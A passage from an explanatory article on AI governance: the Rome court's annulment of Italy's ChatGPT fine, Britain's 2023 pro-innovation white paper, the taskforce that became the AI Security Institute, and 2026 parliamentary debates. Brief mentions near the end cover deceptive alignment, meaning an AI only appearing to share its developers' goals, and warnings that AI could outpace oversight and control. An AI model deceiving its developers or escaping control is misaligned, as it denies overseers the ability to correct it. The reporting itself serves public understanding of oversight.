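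The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, and found only that it should have handed them over the following month. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) overstates this by describing the court as finding that Italy had "no right to judge OpenAI at all". The ruling also does not show that the emergency order of 2023 was unlawful, because OpenAI had challenged the fine and the new campaign, not that order.

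PPC Land is more persuasive in its broader complaint that the case exposes a structural weakness in European enforcement. Under this ruling, a company can change its regulator during an investigation by establishing itself in another EU country. The new regulator can continue the case, but the first one loses the power to finish it. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm notes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the court never examined the alleged breaches, but says that in practice the result "amounts to a defeat on the merits".

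The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no further appeal. The Garante never ruled on its original complaint that ChatGPT gives false information about people. It referred that question to Ireland in the decision that imposed the fine.

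## Britain's white paper and the £100 million taskforce

Britain's government also wanted regulators to rely on existing laws, as the Garante did, but in a way that encouraged the AI industry. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, presented this plan to Parliament on 29 March 2023 in the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The white paper followed a July 2022 policy paper, which had drawn more than 130 responses, and invited further comments until 21 June.

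### Five principles and no new powers

The government set out five principles for AI in every part of the economy:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably, and the people responsible for them should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** People should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
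- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress:** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Existing regulators would interpret these principles in their own fields. Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, so a chatbot answering customers of an online clothes shop would face lighter rules than a similar one helping with medical diagnosis.

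One example in the white paper is a fictional recruitment company that uses AI to shortlist job applicants. The government would encourage the equality, data protection and employment agency regulators to write joint guidance for such companies. The guidance could cover how to detect bias, what information to provide and how people could contest a decision.

A central team in government would support the regulators. It would keep a register of AI risks, look for gaps between regulators' remits and check whether the whole arrangement was working. It would also cover "high impact but low probability" risks, and the white paper gives existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example. The government also promised a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help companies bring new products to market.

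The white paper gave regulators no new legal powers, and its principles had no legal force. The government did not plan to widen any regulator's remit, change the rules on liability or give people new routes to redress. It also rejected a dedicated AI regulator, which the pause letter had asked governments to create.

The government expected to introduce a legal duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. It would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked. The duty would only have required a regulator to show that it had considered each principle, and the regulator could then have decided that its field needed no action.

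Donelan wrote in her foreword that the government had invested over £2.5 billion in AI since 2014, and she listed several newer commitments. The largest was £900 million for a supercomputer and a shared computing facility for AI research. Others paid for research programmes, doctoral places and efforts to attract talent. She earmarked none of this money for regulators, although the government had found in its own research that many of them might lack AI expertise.

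| Time after publication | What the government planned |
|---|---|
| First 6 months | Answer the consultation, send regulators the principles with initial guidance, and publish a roadmap |
| 6 to 12 months | Encourage key regulators to publish their own guidance, and propose ways to monitor the framework |
| After 12 months | Have every central function running in some form, publish a draft risk register and report on whether new law was needed |

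The government missed the first deadline by more than four months, publishing its response to the consultation in February 2024.

### The case for waiting

Donelan argued that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". The government thought rigid rules would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology quickly changed. Sir Patrick Vallance, who had just reviewed digital regulation for the government, had given a similar warning.

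Ministers also thought that existing regulators understood their sectors best and that a new AI regulator would probably conflict with them. Companies had complained that the law was already a confusing patchwork, which hurts small firms most because they can't easily afford to work out which rules apply. Regulators had asked for risk assessments to include the harm from failing to use AI, for example in healthcare. Britain had also left the EU, so it could offer AI companies a different regime from the one the EU was drafting.

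The government's reasoning is sensible for a shortlisting tool or a medical device, which has an obvious regulator, but much weaker for foundation models. The government judged specific action "premature", even though it wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it.

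The white paper did suggest one specific measure, monitoring the computing power used to train large models, possibly with compulsory reporting above a certain size. This resembles part of what the Future of Life Institute wanted, but the government only asked for views on it.

### What critics said that spring

*AI regulation in the UK* (Roberts and Floridi, 2023), published by the Oxford Internet Institute on 4 April, supported the basic design. Roberts and Floridi wrote that it would be inefficient for one regulator to examine a medical device and another to examine the AI inside it. But they objected to leaving regulators with only their existing powers just as companies in every sector were adding models like GPT-4 to their products. Their example was Microsoft, which laid off its AI ethics and society team a month after adding a chatbot to Bing.

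They thought individual regulators might be ill-equipped for language models because the risks span so many areas, from competition and data protection to disinformation and cybersecurity. They also pointed out that the government was weakening protections elsewhere. It was loosening data protection rules, new powers for the competition regulator were badly delayed, and about 4,000 pieces of EU-derived law faced repeal or amendment by the end of the year.

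They also complained that the government was moving too slowly. The white paper had already come out a year late, and they saw "no justifiable reason" to delay giving the principles legal force. They warned that if Britain waited, companies would take their guidance from elsewhere, including the EU.

The white paper already contained a partial reply. The central team would identify gaps, and Parliament could then change a regulator's remit or pass new law. But the government set no deadline for closing the gaps the team found, so Roberts and Floridi's argument was stronger on this point. Their remedy was less convincing. They wrote that a statutory footing would give regulators "enhanced powers", but the duty the government was considering would only have required regulators to consider the principles. It would not have let them inspect a model or fine its developer.

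AI has no agreed definition, so the government avoided a strict one in the white paper and described two characteristics instead. It called AI systems adaptive, because they learn patterns that people often can't easily see in the data, and autonomous, because some can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control.

The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, joked that the white paper took 20 pages to reach this "big problem", but called the government's answer sensible. For example, it said a tool that helps legal researchers predict judgments needs different treatment from an identical one sold to the public as legal advice. It also said Britain should worry more about getting innovations to market than about regulation or definitions.

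Some respondents to the 2022 policy paper had found the definition hard to use on its own and asked how regulators would keep it consistent. The government planned to let regulators write their own versions and to help align them where they differed. Varying definitions were tolerable while no legal obligation depended on the wording, but they would cause real difficulty if Parliament attached duties or penalties to "AI" as such.

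### Growth and safety in the April announcement

The government first announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March, in an update to its foreign and defence policy. On 24 April it announced the taskforce's initial £100 million in funding, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. It is unclear from independent sources whether or how the Guardian covered the announcement.

The taskforce's £100 million was start-up funding. The government described it as coming on top of about £900 million for computing, which Donelan had listed in March. The taskforce would help ensure that officials invested the £900 million strategically, but that money was not part of its budget.

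According to the press release, the £100 million would fund infrastructure for foundation models and the purchase of AI for public services. The government hoped this spending would create opportunities for British companies. It expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

The taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would advise them on setting it up until they named a chair that summer. The government modelled the taskforce on the Covid vaccines taskforce, which had brought in outside experts to secure vaccines quickly. That comparison suits buying AI systems better than it suits safety research, where it is much less clear what would count as success.

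The press release describes the aim as both economic and protective. "Safe" or "safety" appears in the headline and in most of the main passages. Donelan called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and said the taskforce would prioritise them.

The details are more about economic growth and national control than safety. The only forecasts are that foundation models could triple the growth rate of national productivity and raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. The government wanted "sovereign" capabilities, meaning ones under Britain's control, and both uses it named for the money served that goal. It did not say what share, if any, would go to safety research, and it named no specific danger from AI. Of the people quoted, only Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, spoke of managing risks.

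Donelan also said safety mattered because it would give the public and businesses the trust to adopt AI. In April 2023, then, the taskforce was mainly a programme for growth and national capability, and the government valued safety largely because it would help AI to spread.

### From taskforce to security institute

The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. The press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes safety research as "a key focus" for the coming months, ahead of an international AI safety summit that Britain would host that year. It does not mention the public-service pilots or procurement.

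Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI progress since 2018. He said AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to give up personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them.

AI companies promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The promise was voluntary, but it probably shaped the organisation more than the original spending plan did, because it allowed government researchers to test powerful models themselves.

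The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. In its response to the white paper consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government called the institute the world's first government-backed organisation of its kind.

In February 2025 the name changed again, to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The blog Smart AI Trends (2026) overstates the change in focus when it describes a turn from general safety research towards specific threats, above all AI-assisted weapons development. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still lists among the institute's tasks research into "deceptive alignment", the possibility that an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals.

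AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister. They test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. In one case, two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

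On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a broader danger. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham, a Labour politician, credited his Conservative predecessor Sunak with founding the institute.

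Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of the technology for good. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is five times the taskforce's original funding, but AISI will not receive all of it.

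### Law without an AI act

Parliament has not caught up with the institute's work. In February 2026, Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, complained that Britain's approach was still "wait and see, voluntary, partial" (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). The government's legislative programme that May contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Labour ministers have largely kept the Conservative white paper's reasoning. In a parliamentary answer, Narayan wrote that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

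One narrower change, a new section of data protection law on automated decisions about individuals, took effect in February 2026, according to Smart AI Trends. In September the government declined to back the MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but it was exploring more targeted measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

New rules would come mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November. It would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. An amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.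 Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that a new clause in the bill would go much further, giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

In November a committee of MPs found ten gaps in Britain's protections. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and has no legal right to examine a model. Companies don't have to report incidents, and no authority can stop them from releasing a dangerous system. The committee recommended targeted legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

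The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law of this kind on 6 December. Corbett (2026) quotes him in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. According to Constantin, he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models.

Companies can withdraw, as OpenAI did from Italy in 2023, though it came back within a month. Compulsory testing before release would cost developers far more than the notices and forms that allowed ChatGPT to return, so the risk of withdrawal from Britain may be greater. But Reynolds's argument also shows how much AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.
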